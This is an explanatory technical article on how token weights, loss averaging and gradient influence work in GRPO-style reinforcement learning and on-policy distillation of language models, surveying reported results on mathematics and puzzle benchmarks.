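# Equal or unequal token weights in reinforcement learning and distillation of language models

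## How language models are trained token by token

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. After a model has learned from a large body of existing text, its developers usually train it further on its own answers. They sample an answer, have an answer checker or another model judge it, and adjust the parameters to make its tokens more or less probable. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is the sum of one term per token, and by default every term counts equally. Token weighting multiplies each term by its own factor. Researchers disagree about which tokens should get the larger factors. Some methods reduce the weight of tokens where the model is uncertain, while others increase it, and researchers report accuracy gains from both.

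### Next-token probabilities

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. The prefix at position $t$ is the prompt together with all tokens before $y_t$; call it $c_t$. Given a prefix, the network outputs one real number $z_v$, a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary $\mathcal V$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid c_t) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal V} e^{z_j}},$$

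where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. With only three tokens in the vocabulary and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sampler draws $y_t$ from this distribution, appends it to the prefix, and the network computes the next set of logits.

Entropy measures how spread out a next-token distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal V} \pi(v) \log \pi(v).$$

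Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The three-token distribution above has an entropy of 0.83 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Raising the largest logit from 2 to 6 reduces the entropy to 0.06 nats.

Because the model picks each token given the ones before it, the probability of a whole answer is a product of next-token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

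$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t).$$

This is why a judgement on a whole answer ends up as a sum of per-token terms.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning starts from rollouts, which are complete answers sampled from the model being trained. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution and return a reward $R$ of 1 or 0. Most of the experiments on token weights use three sets of such problems: AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 30 problems a year; HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, with 30 in the 2025 set; and MATH-500, with 500 generally easier problems. On a 30-problem test, each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points, more than the one or two points that can separate two methods. Researchers sample several answers per problem and report either avg@k, the mean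 accuracy over $k$ answers, or pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ answers solves.

The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$. The checker is not something one can differentiate, but the probabilities are. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) \Big].$$

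This is the policy gradient, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that chooses. Researchers estimate it by sampling rollouts, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the products.

The estimate is noisy when rewards are all-or-nothing. The usual remedy is a baseline $b$, subtracted from the reward. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, a baseline that depends only on the prefix leaves the expected gradient alone, because

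$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c_t)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid c_t) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c_t) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. It measures how much better or worse a rollout did than the baseline, and its sign determines whether the update makes the rollout's tokens more or less probable.

Methods differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization, long the standard choice, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict the reward from each prefix. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the second network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and standardises them:

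$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in rollout $i$ then receives the same advantage $A_i$. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token of a correct rollout gets $+1.73$ and each token of a wrong one gets $-0.58$, even if the token belongs to a sound intermediate step. If only one of the eight is correct, each of its tokens gets $+2.65$, so correct rollouts get more weight per token when they are rarer. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

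GRPO's full objective replaces the log-probability with the ratio between the token's probability under the current model and its probability under the model that generated the rollout. It clips this ratio to a narrow band and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The *DeepSeekMath* runs sampled 64 answers to each question and took a single update after each round of sampling. The two models in the ratio are therefore identical at the update, so the ratio is 1 and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$. In this setting, GRPO is the policy gradient with $A_i$ in place of $R$, apart from the drift penalty and the averaging.

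### Learning from a teacher

Distillation replaces the checker with a second model. The second model is the teacher, usually larger or more specialised, and the model in training is the student. In its older form the teacher writes the answers, and the student learns to predict them token by token. If the teacher's whole next-token distribution $\pi_T$ is available, the student can match that too, by minimising the cross-entropy at each prefix:

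$$-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log \pi_\theta(v) = H(\pi_T) + \sum_v \pi_T(v) \log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}.$$

The teacher's entropy $H(\pi_T)$ does not depend on the student, so the student can only reduce the last sum. That sum is the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, a measure of mismatch averaged over the teacher's probabilities. Reverse KL swaps the two models and averages over the student's:

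$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the distributions agree, but they rank imperfect students differently. Suppose a teacher gives 0.49 to each of two good continuations and 0.02 to a bad one. A narrow student gives 0.98 to the first good continuation and 0.01 to each of the others, while a vague student gives a third to each. Forward KL is 1.58 for the narrow student and 0.32 for the vague one, because the narrow student gives only 0.01 to a continuation that the teacher gives 0.49. Reverse KL narrowly flips the order, at 0.63 for the narrow student and 0.68 for the vague one, because it penalizes missing one good continuation much less than putting probability on the bad one.

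Whichever divergence is used, a student trained on teacher-written text learns to continue the teacher's prefixes, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake leads to prefixes unlike those in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. According to a theorem about imitation learning, if a learner disagrees with an expert at rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own path, its loss over $L$ steps can grow like $\epsilon L^2$. Repeatedly collecting the expert's corrections on the learner's path can reduce this to $\epsilon L$. Lambert treats the result only as an analogy, since it counts outright disagreements while distillation compares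 whole distributions. Still, the analogy suggests that errors could build up quickly in answers that run to thousands of tokens.

The remedy is to let the student write and have the teacher supply probabilities for what it wrote. This is on-policy distillation, and its standard loss is reverse KL summed along the student's rollouts:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid c_t)\big).$$

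Computing this exactly takes a sum over the full vocabulary at every position, which is expensive in memory. There is a cheaper route. Let $q_t$ and $p_t$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the sampled token $y_t$. The log-probability gap of that token is

$$d_t = \log q_t - \log p_t.$$

Differentiating the reverse KL at a fixed prefix gives $-\mathbb E_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}[\, d_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\,]$, because the leftover term vanishes for the same reason that a baseline's contribution does. The student has already sampled $y_t$ from $\pi_\theta$, so that token gives an unbiased estimate, and the teacher needs to provide only one number per position. If the student gave the sampled token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the gap $d_t$ is $-1.79$ and the update makes the token less likely. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues,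 2026) points out that this is an ordinary policy-gradient step with the gap as the per-token reward.

According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the sampled-token form is the most widely adopted. This form ignores how the choice of $y_t$ affects which prefixes come later. Thinking Machines Lab tried attributing later gaps partly to earlier tokens and found no improvement in practice.

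On-policy distillation is attractive because it can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, who started both methods from the same kind of distilled 8-billion-parameter student. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. The comparison assumes that a strong teacher is already available and leaves out the compute needed to train it.

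A separate teacher turns out to be optional. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used one model in both roles. The student gets only the problem, while the teacher's prompt also contains a reference solution $y^\star$ and a request to solve the problem afresh. The teacher writes nothing; a single pass over the student's rollout yields its next-token distributions. The loss for this self-distillation with a privileged teacher is

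$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{self}}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y^\star, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$ and the teacher keeps the model's initial parameters throughout. In practice the method also caps the contribution of each vocabulary entry, so that a few extreme entries cannot dominate.

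Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL as the divergence here by experiment. On AIME 2025, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 36.7 to 43.9 (avg@12) after 50 steps with forward KL, but only to 37.5 with reverse KL. They also compared losses on the 4-billion-parameter model. The full-vocabulary loss had pass@8 scores of 84.1 on AIME 2025 and 60.0 on HMMT 2025, against 82.1 and 57.3 for the sampled-token loss. Both differences are smaller than one problem, so they are weak evidence for preferring the full-vocabulary loss, which takes more compute.

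How self-distillation compares with GRPO depends on model size. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, the smallest model's best checkpoint scored 43.4 with self-distillation and 37.7 with GRPO. At 8 billion parameters, the best checkpoints scored 64.8 and 64.0, and self-distillation's checkpoint at step 100, which was not selected for its score, reached 63.4. Self-distillation much more clearly reduced the amount of generated text, using one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem where GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 each. In the small-model run, more than half of GRPO's batches within 100 steps contained only groups with identical rewards and so produced no gradient.

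### One objective for both

Reinforcement learning and distillation now look very alike. Each takes the log-probability of a sampled token and multiplies it by a number. *DeepSeekMath* had already put several training methods into a common template of this kind, with a "gradient coefficient" in front of each token's log-probability gradient. For the purpose of studying weights it helps to split that coefficient in two:

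$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb E \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, s_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the signal from the reward or teacher, and $w_t$ is the token weight. Both are treated as constants when computing the gradient. Uniform weighting means $w_t = 1$ for every token.

| Method | Who writes the text | Signal $s_t$ | Weight $w_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on teacher-written answers | teacher | 1 | 1 |
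| GRPO, one update per batch | student | $A_i$, the same for the whole rollout | 1 |
| Sampled-token on-policy distillation | student | $d_t$, different at each token | 1 |

With $w_t = 1$, setting $s_t = A_i$ gives the GRPO gradient derived above, and setting $s_t = d_t$ gives the sampled-token distillation gradient. Whether to divide by the number of tokens in each rollout or in the whole batch is a separate choice with its own effects. Losses over the full vocabulary also fit this form if we add an inner sum over vocabulary entries. Under forward KL, each entry $v$ has the signal $\pi_T(v \mid c_t)$, and $w_t$ multiplies the whole inner sum.

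Only the product $w_t s_t$ enters the gradient, so the split between the two factors is mathematically arbitrary. It is useful because it separates the reward's or teacher's assessment of a token from how much the trainer chooses to rely on that assessment. Some weights serve a different purpose. The distillation loss in *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model, has this three-factor form, but its weight corrects for a mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the model under training.

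This matters in practice because on-policy distillation has become a regular stage in building open models. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 as model families that use it. The stage often merges several specialist teachers into one student. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 had nine teachers.

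Setting $w_t = 1$ for every token treats the privileged teacher's target as equally reliable at every prefix the student reaches. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to this in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, and such uniform reliability is hard to believe of any teacher. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Respecting Self-Uncertainty in On-Policy Self-Distillation for Efficient LLM Reasoning* that the teacher's entropy varies a great deal along a single answer. It is low in the middle of an arithmetic step and high where a solution could proceed in several ways, such as by induction or by listing cases. A teacher that spreads its probability over many tokens may be giving poor guidance, but it may also have reached the one place where the choice of token decides whether the rest of the answer is correct.

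## Equal weight and equal influence

The loss in the previous section gives every token the weight 1, but a trainer still has to average it over thousands of tokens. The average can treat all tokens alike or all answers alike, but not both when answers differ in length. A token's influence is the size of the gradient it contributes, which depends on the training signal and on the token's probability under the model, so two tokens with the same weight can differ in influence by a factor of a hundred.

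### Averaging over tokens or over answers

Suppose a model writes two answers to the same prompt, one of 100 tokens and one of 900. Averaging the loss over all 1,000 tokens gives each token a weight of 1/1,000, so the long answer gets 90% of the total weight. Averaging within each answer first, and then across the two answers, gives each answer half of the total weight. A token then has a weight of 1/200 in the short answer and 1/1,800 in the long one, so the short answer's tokens count nine times as much.

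GRPO in its original form averages within answers first. If $T_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the term for its token $t$, the rollout's own average is $\bar\ell_i = (\ell_{i,1} + \dots + \ell_{i,T_i})/T_i$, and the loss for the group is

$$\frac{\bar\ell_1 + \dots + \bar\ell_G}{G}.$$

*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces this with a mean over all the tokens in the group, $\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$. The paper argues that GRPO gives too little weight to the tokens of long answers. A long correct answer may contain steps worth learning, while very long answers often contain gibberish or repetition, and GRPO penalises each repeated token only weakly. In the *DAPO* runs, entropy and answer length rose more under GRPO's averaging.

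*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the effect of dividing by $T_i$ depends on the sign of the advantage. A correct answer gets a larger push per token if it is short, which favours brevity. But a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token if it is long, so a model can soften the penalty by making the answer longer. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant $C$, such as the maximum answer length, instead of $T_i$.

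| Scheme | Weight in the 100-token answer | Weight in the 900-token answer | Long answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/200 | 1/1,800 | 50% |
| *DAPO* | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 90% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1/(2C) | 1/(2C) | 90% |

*DAPO* and Dr. GRPO give tokens the same relative weights within a group, but not across groups. If the answers to one prompt total 1,000 tokens and the answers to another total 10,000, *DAPO*'s token mean within each group gives tokens in the first group ten times the weight of tokens in the second. Dr. GRPO's constant divisor gives all tokens the same weight. This also matches the policy gradient derived earlier, which sums over tokens without dividing by length.

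Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which affects how much each prompt counts. For a group of eight answers with one correct, the absolute advantages add up to 5.3 with the division and 1.75 without it. With four correct, they add up to 8 and 4. The division therefore raises the total for the prompt with one correct answer from 44% to 66% of the total for the prompt with four. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because it favours prompts that are very hard or very easy for the model.

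*DAPO* added its changes one after another to the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the token mean raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 41 to 42 (avg@32), a gain of less than a third of a problem. The paper gives stability and healthier growth in length as the main benefits. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found a difference mainly in length. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, its answers kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. That experiment removed both divisions at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

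Some findings do not depend on the averaging scheme. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on correct answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and finds the same trends with Dr. GRPO's averaging as with GRPO's. The token mean has remained a common choice. For example, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses it by default.

The code for a method sometimes averages differently from the formula in the paper. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization and found that all five divided by answer length, although the method's objective does not. They suspect a habit carried over from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

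### From weight to influence

Now suppose that the average gives each token the same weight. To see what a single token contributes, take on-policy distillation with the loss that Shao and colleagues analysed, half the square of the log-probability gap $d_t$ between teacher and student:

$$\ell_t = \tfrac{1}{2} d_t^2.$$

This loss goes by the name K2, after a 2020 blog post by John Schulman on approximating KL divergence. The teacher's log-probability is a constant, so only the student's term has a gradient. Differentiating the softmax with respect to the vector of logits $z$ gives

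$$\nabla_z \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) = e_{y_t} - \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t),$$

where $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 at the sampled token and 0 everywhere else. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_z \ell_t = -d_t\,\big(e_{y_t} - \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)\big).$$

This is the gradient of the sampled-token distillation loss in the previous section, so what follows applies to both.

Write $p$ for the student's probability of the sampled token. The gradient on that token's logit has size $|d_t|(1-p)$. For every other token $v$ the size is $|d_t|\,\pi_\theta(v \mid c_t)$. The probabilities of these other tokens sum to $1-p$, so together they contribute another $|d_t|(1-p)$. Adding up the absolute values gives the total:

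$$\|\nabla_z \ell_t\|_1 = 2\,|d_t|\,(1-p).$$

A token's influence is thus the difference between the student's and the teacher's log probabilities for it, multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as the student becomes certain. Three examples show how widely this product can vary. The last column multiplies the influence by the probability that the student samples the token.

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Gap $d_t$ | Influence when sampled | Influence × student's probability |
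|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | −4.61 | 9.2 | 0.0009 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.98 | 0.7 | −0.34 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The first row is a disagreement about a token that neither model would normally produce. If the student does sample it, that one token has about 17 times the influence of the token in the second row, where the teacher wants to halve a probability of 0.6. On average over many visits to such prefixes, the order flips, and the second token contributes about 360 times as much as the first. Large influence when sampled is therefore compatible with a tiny expected contribution. A single batch, however, contains only the tokens that happened to come up, and one rare draw can outweigh a good many ordinary tokens. (The last column is an average of sizes. Updates from different tokens at the same prefix can partly cancel, so the size of the average update may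 be smaller.)

Shao and colleagues measured how concentrated influence is in practice. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model as the student, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the teacher and hard mathematics problems as prompts. On rollouts from the trained student, the 5% of tokens with the largest absolute gaps accounted for 54.1% of the summed gradient norms, and the top 10% accounted for 74.6%. Under equal influence, these shares would have been 5% and 10%. The shares were much smaller when tokens were ranked by the student's entropy (23.7% and 42.4%) or by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of mismatch between the two full distributions (28.4% and 47.3%). This comparison favors the gap, which is one of the two factors in the norm, but the concentration is still high. The other factor adds to it. In a separate sample of 1.18 million tokens from midway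 through training, large gaps were more common among tokens to which the student had assigned low probability, so the two factors tended to be large together.

These norms are measured at the logits. How far the parameters move also depends on the layers below, where gradients from different tokens can reinforce or cancel one another.

Clipping the signal is a simple way to limit the extremes. Kimi K3 uses the log-probability gap as a per-token reward in its distillation stage, and according to Shao and colleagues, its developers clip that reward for stability. If the bounds were −1 and 1, the value for the first token in the table would drop from 9.2 to 2.0, and the other two values would stay the same. Clipping limits the influence of large gaps but does not change the factor $1-p$.

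Trainers also commonly clip the gradient of the whole batch, scaling it down whenever its norm exceeds a limit. This shrinks all tokens' contributions by the same factor, so an outlier keeps its share of the update, but a few extreme tokens can no longer cause an outsized step. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports that without this clipping, in experiments on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown-3, large contributions can dominate an update and training with reverse KL becomes less stable.

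### Damping unlikely tokens in reinforcement learning

The factor $1-p$ comes from the softmax, so it also appears in reinforcement learning. In GRPO, while the ratio is still 1, a token's influence is $2|A_i|(1-p)$. In the earlier example with two correct answers out of eight, every token of a correct answer had an advantage of 1.73. A token with probability 0.1 therefore has an influence of 3.1, and one with probability 0.99 has an influence of 0.035. The influence differs by a factor of 90, although the two tokens have equal weights and signals.

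Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, see this as a defect. They prove that the norm of the gradient reaching any layer's activations lies between two multiples of $1-p$, provided that no layer stretches or shrinks gradients beyond fixed limits. Those limits multiply across dozens of layers, so the two bounds can be very far apart. Their measurements are more convincing. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p$.

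They also tested how the imbalance affects an update, using knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the model must work out which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. They grouped tokens by probability and updated the model on one group at a time. Updating only on tokens below 0.25 produced nearly the same pattern of probability changes as updating on all tokens. It also changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating on those tokens did. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage became more probable, although the objective was to make all of them more probable.

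Their first remedy, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies each token's advantage by

$$w_t = \alpha\, p + (1-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the setting for the puzzles, weights run from 0.7 for the least likely tokens to 1 for tokens with probability 1. This mild correction reduces the 90-fold difference in the example above to 66-fold. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the setting for mathematics, the difference falls only to 82-fold.

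The second remedy, Low-Probability Token Isolation (Lopti), changes the order of updates and keeps the token weights the same. The model first takes a step on tokens with a probability of at most 0.5, then a separate step on the rest. If the first step wrongly lowers the probability of a likely token in a correct answer, that token's factor $1-p$ grows, and so does its influence in the second step. Training did worse than plain GRPO when the likely tokens came first, and it collapsed after the fourth pass through the data. Lopti needs more compute because it updates the model twice.

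Yang and colleagues report that on the puzzles, Advantage Reweighting improved the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 35.9% relative to GRPO, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The gains on mathematics were far smaller. For one training set, the average over six measures was 38.98 with GRPO, 40.01 with reweighting and 39.59 with Lopti. For another, the averages were 39.83, 41.09 and 40.66, in the same order. Combining the two methods brought no further gain on mathematics. On the puzzles, setting $\alpha$ outside the range from 0.2 to 0.3 could give worse results than GRPO. All runs used the same random seed, so it is hard to interpret such a large improvement from such a small change in relative influence, at least until someone repeats the runs with other seeds.

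Le, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping*, pursue the same idea with a different curve. They start from a bound that links smaller gradient norms to better performance on new data, and they propose to shrink the norm by turning unlikely tokens down relative to likely ones. They add that the likely tokens in their rollouts are mostly operators, brackets and variable names, where one slip can ruin a solution. Their method, Token-Regulated GRPO (TR-GRPO), uses the weight

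$$w_t = \operatorname{clip}\big(2\,[\sigma(9p) - 0.25],\; 1.0,\; 1.4\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The published formula divides $p$ by 9, which would give every token a weight of 1. Multiplying by 9 instead fits the range of weights the paper describes and its results for other settings. If the formula multiplies by 9, tokens with a probability below about 0.12 get a weight of 1, and tokens above about 0.33 get 1.4. Unlikely tokens then lose less than a third of their weight relative to likely ones, about as much as under Advantage Reweighting.

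The reported gains are again large on puzzles. Accuracy rose from 0.39 with GRPO to 0.63 for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 0.77 to 0.91 for a 7-billion-parameter model. (If Yang and colleagues measured from the same baseline of 0.39, their percentages correspond to accuracies of about 0.53, 0.54 and 0.57.) In Le and colleagues' control runs, the smaller model scored 0.41 with random weights between 0.5 and 1.5 and 0.39 with reversed weights, so in these runs it mattered which tokens got more weight. On question answering with a search tool, average accuracy rose from 13.84 to 27.29 for one model and from 35.21 to 40.18 for another. The method added about 5% to training time.

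The paper's own search over settings gives one reason for caution. Replacing the 9 in the formula with 7 moves the two thresholds only to about 0.16 and 0.42, yet accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.46. Such a large drop suggests that single runs on this benchmark vary a lot. Gains were also much smaller for some other models, from 0.45 to 0.49 for the 3-billion-parameter base model and from 0.85 to 0.88 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In mathematics, the averages rose from 38.98 to 43.09 and from 39.83 to 42.49, but the GRPO scores match those of Yang and colleagues to the last decimal in every column. Le and colleagues probably reused the earlier results as their baseline, in which case differences between the two groups' set-ups could account for part of the gain.

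The published objective multiplies the ratio by the weight before clipping at an upper limit of 1.24. A weight of 1.4 exceeds that limit from the start, so a likely token in a correct answer would contribute no reward gradient, which is the opposite of the stated aim. A run with weights capped at 1.2, below the limit, scored almost the same (0.62), so the gain does not seem to depend on this detail. But it remains unproven that the gain comes from restoring the influence of likely tokens.

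### Unlikely tokens in teacher-written text

On-policy training is partly protected against unlikely tokens because the student seldom samples them. Text written by a teacher lacks this protection, because the teacher may often write a token to which the student gives a probability of 0.01. Under the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, each occurrence of that token has an influence of $2(1-p) = 1.98$.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, multiplies the loss by the student's own probability and treats that factor as a constant:

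$$\ell_t = -\operatorname{sg}(p)\,\log p,$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ stands for "stop gradient". The motivation comes from rewriting ordinary training on teacher-written text as a policy gradient. An expectation over the student's own samples has to reproduce the effect of a fixed target token. The reward is therefore 1 for the target and 0 for everything else, and a factor of $1/p$ makes up for how rarely the student would have sampled it. That factor explodes for unlikely tokens, and multiplying by $p$ cancels it.

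Influence becomes $2p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.5 when $p$ is one half and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The token at 0.01 drops from 1.98 to 0.02. Since $p\,\nabla\log p = \nabla p$, the rule amounts to raising the probabilities of the target tokens directly instead of their logarithms. The obvious drawback is that Dynamic Fine-Tuning reduces the influence of unlikely tokens whether they are errors in the text or something the student has yet to learn.

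### Restoring influence to confident tokens

The methods so far mostly work on the unlikely tokens. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with the likely ones. In its main experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student learns from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. About 72% of the tokens the student samples have a probability above 0.9, but they receive only about 2.4% of the total gradient. On average, a token below 0.9 thus has roughly a hundred times the influence of one above it.

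Confident tokens carry usable corrections. A student trained only on tokens with a probability above 0.9 improved substantially, though less than a student trained on all tokens. Agreement between the student and teacher therefore doesn't fully justify the small gradients at these tokens.

Their method treats each sampled token as a yes-or-no prediction: either this token comes next or some other token does. With $q$ for the teacher's probability of the sampled token, the loss is the cross-entropy between the two yes-or-no distributions:

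$$\ell_t = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

Its gradient on the sampled token's logit is $p - q$, and the other logits share an equal amount in the opposite direction. Influence is therefore $2|p-q|$, without the logarithm or the factor $1-p$. For the three tokens in the table above, influence changes from 9.2 to 0.0002, from 0.55 to 0.6, and from 0.013 to 0.56. In the main experiment, the share of the gradient at tokens above 0.9 rises from about 2.4% to 46.5%.

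Two other losses help separate the effects of the two changes. GC-OPD, a diagnostic variant by the same researchers, keeps the log-probability gap but removes the factor $1-p$. PowerOPD, an earlier method, keeps the factor and replaces the gap with the bounded quantity $q^5 - p^5$. The scores below are averages over five sets of mathematics problems, and every method used the same training recipe.

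| Student and teacher | Standard | PowerOPD | GC-OPD | Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 44.38 | 45.42 | 49.11 | 51.76 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B-DAPO-RL | 57.36 | 57.80 | 57.88 | 58.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, its 7B version | 43.92 | 44.09 | 44.33 | 44.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 48.05 | 47.90 | 48.44 | 50.13 |

In the first row, most of the gain appears when $1-p$ is removed. PowerOPD scores higher there with its original recipe, at 47.67, but still scores below GC-OPD. In the other rows the differences are small, and the Bernoulli loss leads throughout.

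Cao and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on AIME 2024, which is also one of the five test sets. Without that set, the gain in the first row rises from 7.4 to 7.8 points, so the selection does not explain it. The advantage also held across three training seeds. In the last row, leaving out AIME 2024 shrinks the gain from 2.1 to 1.2 points. A larger step size does not explain the main result either, because the average was 52.58 when the researchers rescaled the Bernoulli loss to match the standard loss's initial gradient norm.

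Making influence still more even, by giving extra weight to confidence ranges with little total gradient, did not help. It changed the four averages by +0.11, +0.27, +0.06 and −0.92. This counts against equal influence as a goal in itself. Shao and colleagues also reported gains on several tests with the opposite approach, a rule called SuRe that further increases the weight of unlikely tokens.

The effect of giving confident tokens more influence also depends on the teacher. On identical rollouts, the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter teachers produce almost the same imbalance under the standard loss, and the Bernoulli loss reduces it by almost the same amount. Yet the gain is 7.4 points with the smaller teacher and 1.0 with the larger one. Cao and colleagues suspect that the smaller teacher's corrections suit the student better, but their attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

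Even if confident tokens contribute only a small share of the gradient, the student may still learn a lot at the prefixes where it is confident. Suppose a prefix has only two possible next tokens, to which the student gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher gives 0.8 and 0.2. The student samples the likely token 90% of the time, which produces a K2 gradient of size 0.02, and the unlikely token 10% of the time, which produces one of size 1.25. Both updates move the student towards the teacher, and the rare one accounts for 85% of the expected correction. Grouping the gradient by the confidence of the sampled token counts that 85% under unlikely tokens, although it corrects the same overconfident prediction. Under the Bernoulli loss, both draws produce the same update, of size 0.2. With a realistic vocabulary the updates are no longer identical, but the example suggests that the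 gains may also come from making the update depend less on which token the student samples.

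## Variance, noise and bias in a token's signal

In the two-token example above, the same prefix produced an update of size 0.02 or 1.25, depending on which token the student sampled. This sampling randomness is one of three defects in a token's training signal, and weighting tokens is a good remedy for only some of them.

Rollout variance comes from the rest of the answer. Under GRPO, a sound opening step gets a positive advantage if the final answer is correct and a negative one if a mistake 500 tokens later makes it wrong. Token-sampling variance arises in distillation when the loss scores only the sampled token at a prefix and ignores the rest of the two distributions. Bias arises when the teacher gives the wrong continuation a higher probability at a prefix, and another rollout through the same prefix repeats the error.

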